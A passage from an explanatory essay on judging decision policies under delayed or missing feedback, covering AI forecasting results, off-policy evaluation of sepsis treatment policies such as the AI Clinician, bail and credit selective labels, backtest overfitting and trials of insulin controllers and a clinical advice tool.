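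100 × √(T/100) = 10√T.

Over a million decisions, regret rises from 1,000 to 10,000. That is still an average of only 1% per decision, and the average keeps shrinking as the learner makes more decisions. In both settings, a learner with late feedback eventually does about as well as the best single option.

"Eventually" can be a long time, though, because the delay is measured by the number of decisions made before a result arrives. A trading program may make 99 decisions in under a second, while a central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year takes more than 12 years to make that many. The analysis also assumes that each result clearly belongs to one decision, which is harder to establish for a loan default with several causes.

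### Forecasting, where outcomes are late but clear

Forecasting lets researchers test whether a delay in feedback is enough to prevent competence. A good forecasting question specifies in advance what counts as a yes, so people rarely dispute the outcome. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

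Even a clear outcome can be a noisy measure of skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an accurate forecaster says 70% while an overconfident one says 90%. If the event happens, the accurate forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the overconfident one's is 0.01, so the overconfident forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time. Over many such questions, the accurate forecaster averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.25, but it takes roughly 80 independent questions to distinguish that difference from chance. A forecaster can answer all 80 at once and wait for the outcomes together.

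*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors reached the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model without using outcomes. A judge graded each stage of the model's research on criteria including whether the sources were reliable and whether the evidence justified a change in the forecast. Invented facts and other serious violations received a reward of −1.

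They also prove that such grades can be better than outcomes for training. If each stage's grade equals the expected final reward, given everything known at that point, then training on the grades moves the policy in the same direction on average as training on outcomes, with less noise. A real rubric will meet this condition only approximately.

The outcomes then served as a test. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the model's Brier score fell from 0.192 before the rubric training to 0.151 with one training algorithm and 0.176 with another. GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. On 126 questions from a prediction market, the model's score fell from 0.162 to 0.147 or 0.160, depending on the algorithm, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark. With so few questions, the smaller improvements could be luck. The design is still sensible, because fast feedback trained the policy and slow,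 trustworthy feedback tested whether the training had worked. The medical experiments had no such test.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depended heavily on selecting the best ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds likely parity with the best human forecasters, although its human baseline dates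 from 2024.

Delayed feedback alone does not prevent competence, at least when outcomes arrive within months. Much of the bots' progress probably came from better general-purpose language models, which learn from text about past events whose outcomes were known before training began, so they did not have to wait for feedback. This works only when there are many similar past cases and the future resembles them, so the tournament results provide little evidence about forecasts that take 20 years to resolve.

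Forecasting also gives more complete feedback than many decisions do. A question resolves regardless of what the forecaster predicted, so a record of past questions includes the outcomes of both good and bad forecasts. Lenders, by contrast, can't observe whether the applicants they declined would have repaid.

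## Estimates from past decisions in medicine, bail and finance

A hospital or lender with thousands of old patient or loan records can try to estimate from them how a different policy would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it puts nobody at risk. But each record shows only what happened after the action taken. If a patient received a high dose and survived, her file doesn't show whether she would have survived on a low one.

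### Reweighting old records

Most methods build on importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble the new policy's choices. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80 of 100 similar patients. Of these 80, 60 survived, as did 12 of the 20 who went without. A new policy would treat only half of such patients, so treated patients are too common in the records. Each of them gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each untreated patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is

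(60 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5) / 100 = 67.5%.

When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general estimator:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the outcome for patient n. At step t, sₜ is the information in the patient's record and aₜ is the action the doctors took. Given sₜ, π_b is the probability that the doctors take that action, and πₑ is its probability under the new policy.

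The estimate can be trusted only if two assumptions hold. One is overlap, which means that in every situation, doctors must sometimes have chosen each action the new policy might choose there. Otherwise, there are no records of that action to reweight.

The other assumption is no unmeasured confounding, meaning the record includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but half look ill to an experienced doctor and half look well. Doctors mostly treat the ones who look ill.

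| | Look ill | Look well | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 45 of 90 survive | 9 of 10 survive | 54 of 100 survive |
| Untreated | 4 of 10 survive | 72 of 90 survive | 76 of 100 survive |

The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, from 40% to 50% and from 80% to 90%. But the records don't include how patients looked, so the drug seems to lower survival from 76% to 54%. Importance sampling would estimate 76% survival under a policy of never treating, when the true figure is 60%. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

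### How long treatments use up the data

Many learned policies recommend exactly one action in each situation. A record then gets a weight of zero unless the doctors took the recommended action at every step. Suppose each record has ten steps, and the doctors have a 1 in 2 chance of taking the recommended action at each step, independently of the others. The chance of a complete match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so an estimate from 17,000 records would depend entirely on the outcomes of about 17 patients.

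Patients whose treatment matches the learned policy throughout are also unlikely to be typical, because shorter stays are more likely to match. If the doctors and the policy have an even chance of agreeing at each step, a patient who stays for four steps has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, and one who stays for 13 has a 1 in 8,192 chance. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in records of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Their test data had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

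With so few matches, the basic estimator gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces some bias. In one comparison using a weighted estimator, a policy of never giving any treatment appeared to perform best. The only patients who matched it had received no fluids or blood-pressure drugs from their doctors, and they were less ill to begin with.

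Another approach is to fit a model of how patients respond and use it to predict the new policy's results. This uses every record and gives less variable estimates, but they can be consistently wrong. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by 5% per step. Survival after a typical stay of 13 steps is worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, so a policy that saved everyone would score about 50 with stays of that length. The model's predicted score for the learned policy was about 70, which implied both no deaths and much shorter stays.

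### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis. Doctors support the blood pressure of sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they vary widely in how much of each they give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

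They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 48 variables per step, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The score was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers used 80% of the records to estimate how often each action led from one state to another. A standard algorithm then found the action with the highest expected score in each state. They repeated this with 500 clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value on the remaining records had the highest lower confidence bound.

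They then evaluated this policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave it a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On this scale, 84.5 implies that at most roughly 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy recommended less fluid on average and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality. The paper called for clinical trials, but its abstract described the value of the AI's choices as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

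Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had shown earlier in 2018 why both kinds of evidence were weak. They trained a similar policy on sepsis records from the same database and plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots for a random policy and for a policy of never treating had the same shape, so this pattern was not good evidence for the learned policy. It arose partly because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most dose levels were also tiny compared with the largest doses, so nearly any recommendation was close to zero on the plot, and patients who received little treatment appeared to have followed it.

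In the same experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. The algorithm therefore favoured minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded failures because doctors had rarely tried it. The recommendations also depended heavily on the clustering algorithm's starting point. With 100 states, policies from different starting points agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

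Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of the system's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did, which they took as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the scoring. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients for whom the AI and the doctors disagreed. The AI could therefore avoid being graded on very sick patients by disagreeing with their doctors, while the doctors' score included those patients' deaths.

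They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within four hours, so the data show a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug in the same step. An algorithm could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour steps, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

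In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the reconstruction was a different system from theirs. Jeter and colleagues had trained it on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, which left out the decision about whether to start treatment. Komorowski's group also argued that one patient's chart proves little. These objections to the reconstruction are fair, but they don't affect the criticism of the original paper's scoring.

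Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because the estimator considered only the healthiest patients. They said this could not explain the AI's score, since the AI recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. That rules out a simple preference for no treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations were representative of the rest. Given the 25 matches in 3,855, those patients may have been few and unusual.

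The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so there was some overlap between the AI's choices and the doctors'. But if doctors choose an action 5% of the time, a policy that always chooses it gives each match a weight of 20, and two such matches in a row give a weight of 400, so a few patients can dominate the result. In a second check, the researchers simulated patients under the doctors' own policy, and the model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with an actual 22.5%. This tested the model where data were plentiful, but not where the AI departed from normal practice.

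One disagreement was about the contract, and better statistics could not have resolved it. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range. Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as what matters to patients, citing trials in which improving short-term measurements led to worse long-term survival. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

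### A narrower question about vasopressin

Doctors usually give patients in septic shock the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add a second one, vasopressin. In a later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients to make just one decision each hour, whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined hospital survival with shorter-term measures such as blood pressure and organ function. They evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

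The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The policy also tended to start it earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy than when they differed (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the policy.

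This design avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems. Doctors' decisions are easier to match to the policy's when the choice is between starting and waiting than when it is among 25 doses, and hourly steps capture more of what happens to the patient. Overlap between the policy and the doctors was still limited. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors eventually gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

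Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away the result. They report an E-value of 1.46. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual calculation first takes the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, and inverting it gives RR = 1.11. Then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46.

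A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole association if it had risk ratios of about 1.46 with both death and agreement with the policy. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives only 1.27. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

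The study also looked for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the policy cannot plausibly affect whether a death falls in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and the study found no significant link (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This result is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. The claimed benefit of 0.81 inverts to 1.23, which is well inside that interval, so the test could have missed a false association as large as the benefit.

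The result also depended on modelling choices, even though the patients were the same in each analysis. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Discounting later rewards slightly more moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

*ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, compares the finding with pooled results from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The guide advises caution about the finding's larger benefit, but notes that patient selection and timing might make the drug more effective than the trials' averages suggest. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah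 said the study does not show that the model makes better decisions than clinicians. A randomised trial in 13 hospitals, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, is comparing lower and higher thresholds for starting the drug.

### Sepsis research in 2026

Newer kinds of policy still need these estimates. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses language models to choose treatments and evaluates the resulting policy on records from the same database as the AI Clinician, with the same four-hour steps and 25 actions. Its evaluation method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model to predict the eventual outcome of following a policy. The researchers trained three such models separately from the one that helped to select treatments, so that the policy would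 not score well merely because of one model's errors. All of these models still learned from the same records, so they could share any bias caused by missing information.

*EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates its sepsis policy with weighted importance sampling and by running the policy on simulated patients generated by a model trained on hospital records. The paper acknowledges that importance sampling has high variance when the policy differs substantially from the doctors' practice, and that the simulated results depend on how faithful the simulation is. Agreement between the two methods would be encouraging, but both would miss a cause that nobody recorded.

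*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to examine the effect of fixed time steps. Doctors make decisions at irregular intervals, but researchers commonly convert the records to a regular schedule before training. The resulting policies adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. Retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness if the test records had been converted in the same way, so researchers can't rule out this kind of fault by setting aside more records from the same data.

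The choice of reward is also unresolved. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls mortality a coarse summary of how a patient fared and also considers recovery from shock and the burden of treatment. It notes that standard off-policy evaluation assumes one fixed reward and so cannot directly rank policies trained for different goals.

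### Bail and the people judges detain

A judge deciding bail chooses whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. The records show whether released defendants came back for their hearings, but not whether jailed defendants would have, a problem called selective labels. An algorithm might recommend releasing people whom judges jailed, so researchers can't simply compare its results with the judges'.

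A 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method, called contraction, which relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of those miss court. Strict judges, who see similar defendants, release 80, and 12 of those miss court. An algorithm ranks the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released and hypothetically jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. If six of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include nine who did, compared with 12 of the 80 released by the strict judges.

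At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to nine missed appearances, compared with 12 for the strict judges' choices. Every outcome is known because the algorithm chose only among people who had been released. The comparison uses equal release rates because any judge can reduce missed appearances by jailing more people.

Contraction can only evaluate policies stricter than the most lenient judges. It provides no information about the ten defendants those judges jailed. The nine missed appearances also reflect two rounds of screening, because a lenient judge screens the defendants first and the algorithm then screens those the judge released. If the judge noticed something worrying that wasn't in the file, the algorithm benefits from that. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and instead formally derives what researchers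 can learn from random assignment.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from simulations using New York City data. In their main analysis, where "crime" meant failure to appear, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Unlike contraction, these simulations have the algorithm release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate these people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, so the exact figures depend on assumptions about what judges see in court.

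*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if judges use information the algorithm lacks, the data generally support only a range of values for the algorithm's accuracy and fairness. Getting a single value requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded traits, release is unrelated to the outcome, and that people with every combination of traits have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption, called overlap, is often unreasonable because some defendants are ineligible for bail under any judge.

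That paper suggests filling the gap with the experts' agreement. Where experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, researchers can treat the refusal as if it were a bad outcome. A model can then learn some of what experienced judges know. But if the judges share a prejudice, the model learns that too, and the records contain no released defendants whose outcomes could show that the judges were wrong.

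Whether a defendant's outcome is known also depends on whether they could pay bail, not just on whether the judge trusted them. A judge may set bail intending that the defendant will pay it and go home, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that someone who can't raise the money may stay in jail anyway.

### What a missed hearing leaves open

Even complete records of who came to court would not determine what a bail policy should do. In the contraction example, the algorithm jailed ten people to prevent six missed appearances, so four were jailed who would have come to court. Two judges can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the tradeoff is acceptable, since one may worry more about delays to trials and the other about defendants losing their jobs while in jail.

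Failure to appear also covers different kinds of behaviour, from leaving the country to missing a bus. New York law at the time directed judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many other places also allow them to consider danger to the public. In those places, a judge who detains someone because of a threat to a witness may look like a poor predictor of court attendance even though she is following the law. To address this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether their gains worsened other outcomes, such as violent crime or racial disparities.

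A risk score also doesn't measure the effect of the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that many arguments about cash bail concern its effect on an individual, such as whether it punishes poor people or deters them from missing court. Settling them requires comparing how the same person would fare with and without bail. A prediction that someone has a 20% chance of missing court doesn't show whether bail, or a text message the day before, would reduce that chance.

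### Missing outcomes in credit

Lenders face the same gap, but their outcome is easier to interpret. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 600 and nobody below it, there is no overlap below 600. The lender can use old records to work out what would have happened with a cut-off of 650, because it knows how everyone above 650 performed. It can't work out the result of lowering the cut-off to 550 without assumptions about people who never received a loan.

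*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that loan applicants also decide whether to accept the terms a lender offers, probably using private information. Someone who expects to lose her job may accept a high interest rate that a more secure applicant would refuse. The paper develops ways to bound an algorithm's performance without assuming that such information doesn't matter.

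Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 70 of them default. With no assumptions about the 300 declined applicants, the bounds on the default rate for all 1,000 are 7%, if none of the 300 would default, and 37%, if all of them would. If the lender assumes that declined applicants would default at between one and three times the rate of approved ones, they would add 30 to 90 defaults, and the range narrows to between 10% and 16%.

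The figure "three times" is an assumption that does not come from the data, but stating it explicitly lets a regulator or an experienced loan officer dispute it. The dispute may not matter if a new policy looks profitable across the whole range, but the records provide little support for a policy that becomes unprofitable at a ratio of 1.2.

### Backtests and the best of a thousand strategies

Investment firms backtest trading strategies, meaning they test them on old prices. They rarely have the lender's problem, because they can see the market price whether or not they bought. As long as a firm's orders are too small to affect prices, it can work out what almost any strategy would have earned. But this also lets a firm test so many strategies that some will look good by luck.

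The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy without skill has a true ratio of zero. Its annual ratio, measured over five years, will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. If a firm tests 1,000 independent strategies of this kind, the best will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above zero. That is a ratio of 3.24/√5, or about 1.45, which would impress most investors.

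The best result grows slowly with the number of attempts, averaging about 0.69 for ten skill-free strategies, 1.12 for a hundred and 2.2 for a million. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, note that analysts can now backtest millions of strategies or more. Searching for the best neural network or program has the same effect in engineering, but an engineer can test the winner in new simulated trials the same day, while a trader has only one market history to test on.

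Bailey and López de Prado therefore raise the standard that a strategy has to meet. They begin by estimating SR₀, the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − c) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

N is the number of independent strategies tried, σ is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, c is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 1,000 strategies, the part in square brackets is 3.26, close to the exact value of 3.24. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

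DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)],

where SR is the strategy's own ratio and T is the number of returns. SR and SR₀ must be on the same timescale as the returns, so annual ratios need converting for daily data. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ exceeds 3 if extreme returns are more common than on a bell curve. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that luck in the search is an unlikely explanation.

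Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years of daily returns. Judged alone, that is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. But luck alone would be expected to produce a best ratio of about 1.45 among that many strategies, and 2.0 is (2.0 − 1.45) × √5, or 1.23, standard deviations above that. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore about 0.89, short of the usual standard of 0.95. If the returns also had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the deflated ratio would fall to about 0.84. A strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss therefore needs a better record to be equally convincing.

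The correction depends on knowing N, the number of strategies tried. If the firm tries 1,000 strategies, the best one will have a ratio of 1.45 on average through luck alone. An investor who sees only that winner and assumes it was the only attempt would think it looks like a discovery. N is also hard to count, because 1,000 small variations on one idea behave like far fewer independent strategies, and analysts may not record the ideas they abandoned early.

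Another option is to limit the number of attempts in advance. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a minimum backtest length for a given number of attempts. If 1,000 independent strategies have no skill, the best is still expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 unless the data cover more than about 10.5 years. Choosing the AI Clinician's policy from 500 models carried a similar risk, but its developers evaluated the chosen policy on data from separate hospitals. That protected the final estimate from luck in the selection, though not from confounding or poor overlap.

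Even a correctly deflated result becomes less reliable when markets change, because the formula assesses only whether a strategy was skilful during the period in the data. A strategy that worked while interest rates were falling may fail when they rise, and a real pattern can disappear once enough traders act on it. Using 20 years of data instead of five reduces the role of luck but includes older markets that may not resemble today's. A firm can compare results across different periods, but it can't test a strategy on conditions that haven't occurred yet.

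### Which assumptions can be checked

The table shows where each kind of estimate is weakest.

| Estimate | Overlap | Unrecorded causes | Luck in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses | Very thin over long stays | Likely, since doctors see more than the record | Reduced by testing on other hospitals |
| Vasopressin timing | Better, but few exact matches in timing | Modest ones could explain the result | Reduced in the same way, though results vary with modelling choices |
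| Bail | None for people whom no judge releases | Likely, though random assignment of judges helps | Usually modest, given many cases |
| Credit | None below a fixed cut-off | Likely, since borrowers know their own plans | Usually modest, given many loans |
| Trading backtests | Not needed if trades are small | Mostly irrelevant to past returns | Severe |

Overlap is the easiest to check, and researchers can do it before looking at any outcomes. They can count how many records match the new policy and compare those patients with the rest. Few readers would have considered the estimated benefit for sepsis patients reliable if it had been reported alongside the number of matching patients, which was 25. If the count is low, Gottesman and colleagues recommend restricting the policy to actions close to what doctors already do, or letting it recommend several options. A lender can similarly limit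 a new rule to small changes around its present cut-off. Such limits make the estimate more credible but exclude policies that differ radically from current practice.

Investigators can check for luck in the search if someone kept a complete log of the attempts. The check therefore depends partly on honest record-keeping, which an outside investor often can't verify. Changes over time become visible only as new outcomes arrive, which takes days for a trading strategy and years for a mortgage.

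Unrecorded causes are the hardest problem for estimates from past decisions in medicine, bail and credit. An E-value or a range of default rates can show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion, but someone still has to judge whether a cause that strong exists. Assigning the action at random addresses the problem directly, because nothing about the patient, defendant or borrower can then influence who receives it.

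## Trials in clinics, courts and lending

Random assignment would have corrected the misleading result in the earlier example of 200 patients with identical records, half of whom looked ill to their doctors. The drug seemed to lower survival from 76% to 54%. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, each group would have had about 50 patients who looked ill and 50 who looked well. About 70 of the 100 treated patients would have survived (25 who looked ill and 45 who looked well), compared with 60 of the 100 untreated ones (20 and 40). The comparison would have shown the true benefit of ten percentage points, even though nobody had recorded how the patients looked.

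Random assignment doesn't determine which outcome matters, and most trials are too small to reveal much about rare harms. A trial also tests only the version of the system in use at the time.

Some trials let a policy act directly, while others show its advice to a person who then decides. If people ignore that advice, a good policy can fail the trial and a bad one can look harmless.

| System | Final decision | Size and comparison | Time to the main outcome |
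|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ insulin controller | Controller | 168 people, with or without automation | Minutes, averaged over six months |
| Learned insulin dosing | Doctors | 16 patients, no comparison group | Five days |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Clinicians | 9,691 patients, with or without the tool | 14 days |
| Risk score in Wisconsin | Judge | 1,891 cases in interim data, with or without the score | Up to two years |
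| Car-loan equation | Equation | About 2 million applications, equation or human underwriters | Months to years |

### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to a pump through a controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. This is calculated from the sensor readings, so no one has to judge the case.

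Developers can first test these controllers on simulated patients. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for their animal trials, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, and it models errors in the sensor and pump. Simulating a day of treatment takes under two seconds, so simulating a year for all 300 takes at most about two and a half days.

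The acceptance covers preclinical work, and trials in people still have to follow. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out bad designs. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin varies over the day, which the simulator didn't model until the 2017 version. A controller tuned on the earlier versions could have passed every simulated test without being tested on a morning rise in glucose.

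In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system. (A pivotal trial is the main study behind an application for approval.) They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the system or to a pump and sensor without automation. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

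A smaller trial of a different controller found a similar benefit. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used each treatment for 12 days at home without remote monitoring. Median time in range was 69% with automation and 61% without. Time below 3.9 mmol/L, where patients risk confusion or fainting, fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. The researchers had designed the controller to be less aggressive than an earlier version, which may have made it safer but reduced time in range.

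Studies without a comparison group can report much larger gains. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* followed young patients who switched from daily injections, and their time in range rose from 46.9% to 73.4%. But it had already improved significantly while they used the new pump with the automation off. The 26.5-point gain therefore combines the effects of the pump, the controller and whatever else changed that year. These patients also started lower than the adults in the trials, so they had more room to improve.

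All of this evidence concerns controllers that engineers designed. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G and 780G calculate doses mainly from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been there and how fast it is changing. Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use a model to predict glucose and adjust the dose accordingly. Some of these systems adapt to each user's insulin needs by adjusting a few settings within a rule that engineers wrote. Their success shows that the task suits automatic control, but it is only indirect evidence for a trained policy.

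### Insulin doses from a learned policy

The best-known trial of a learned insulin policy is much weaker. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One neural network learned to predict how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. Its predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range. A second network learned to choose doses through reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding actions that lead to good results. It practised on the first network and also imitated doctors' doses to keep its own within a reasonable range.

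The researchers tested the system in stages. For 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They also reported that patients whose actual doses had been close to the system's did best. This kind of evidence proved misleading in the AI Clinician dispute.

Then, for five days, 16 patients received doses based on the system's advice. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. The trial tested doctors advised by the system, who adopted 90.2% of its recommendations.

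The trial had no comparison group, and the hospital had admitted these patients to improve their glucose control. Doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would probably have achieved some improvement in five days too, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain came from the system. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low glucose, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Wang and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and call for a large randomised trial.

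Later studies have explored safer designs but have not run that trial. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (January 2026) combines a learned policy with a model-based component that limits its doses, much like a shield, and tests the combination on 20 simulated patients. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) aimed to learn doses from glucose-monitor data, which leave the same gaps as the hospital records in the sepsis studies.

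### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful, but the officer decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI partnered with Penda on the study.

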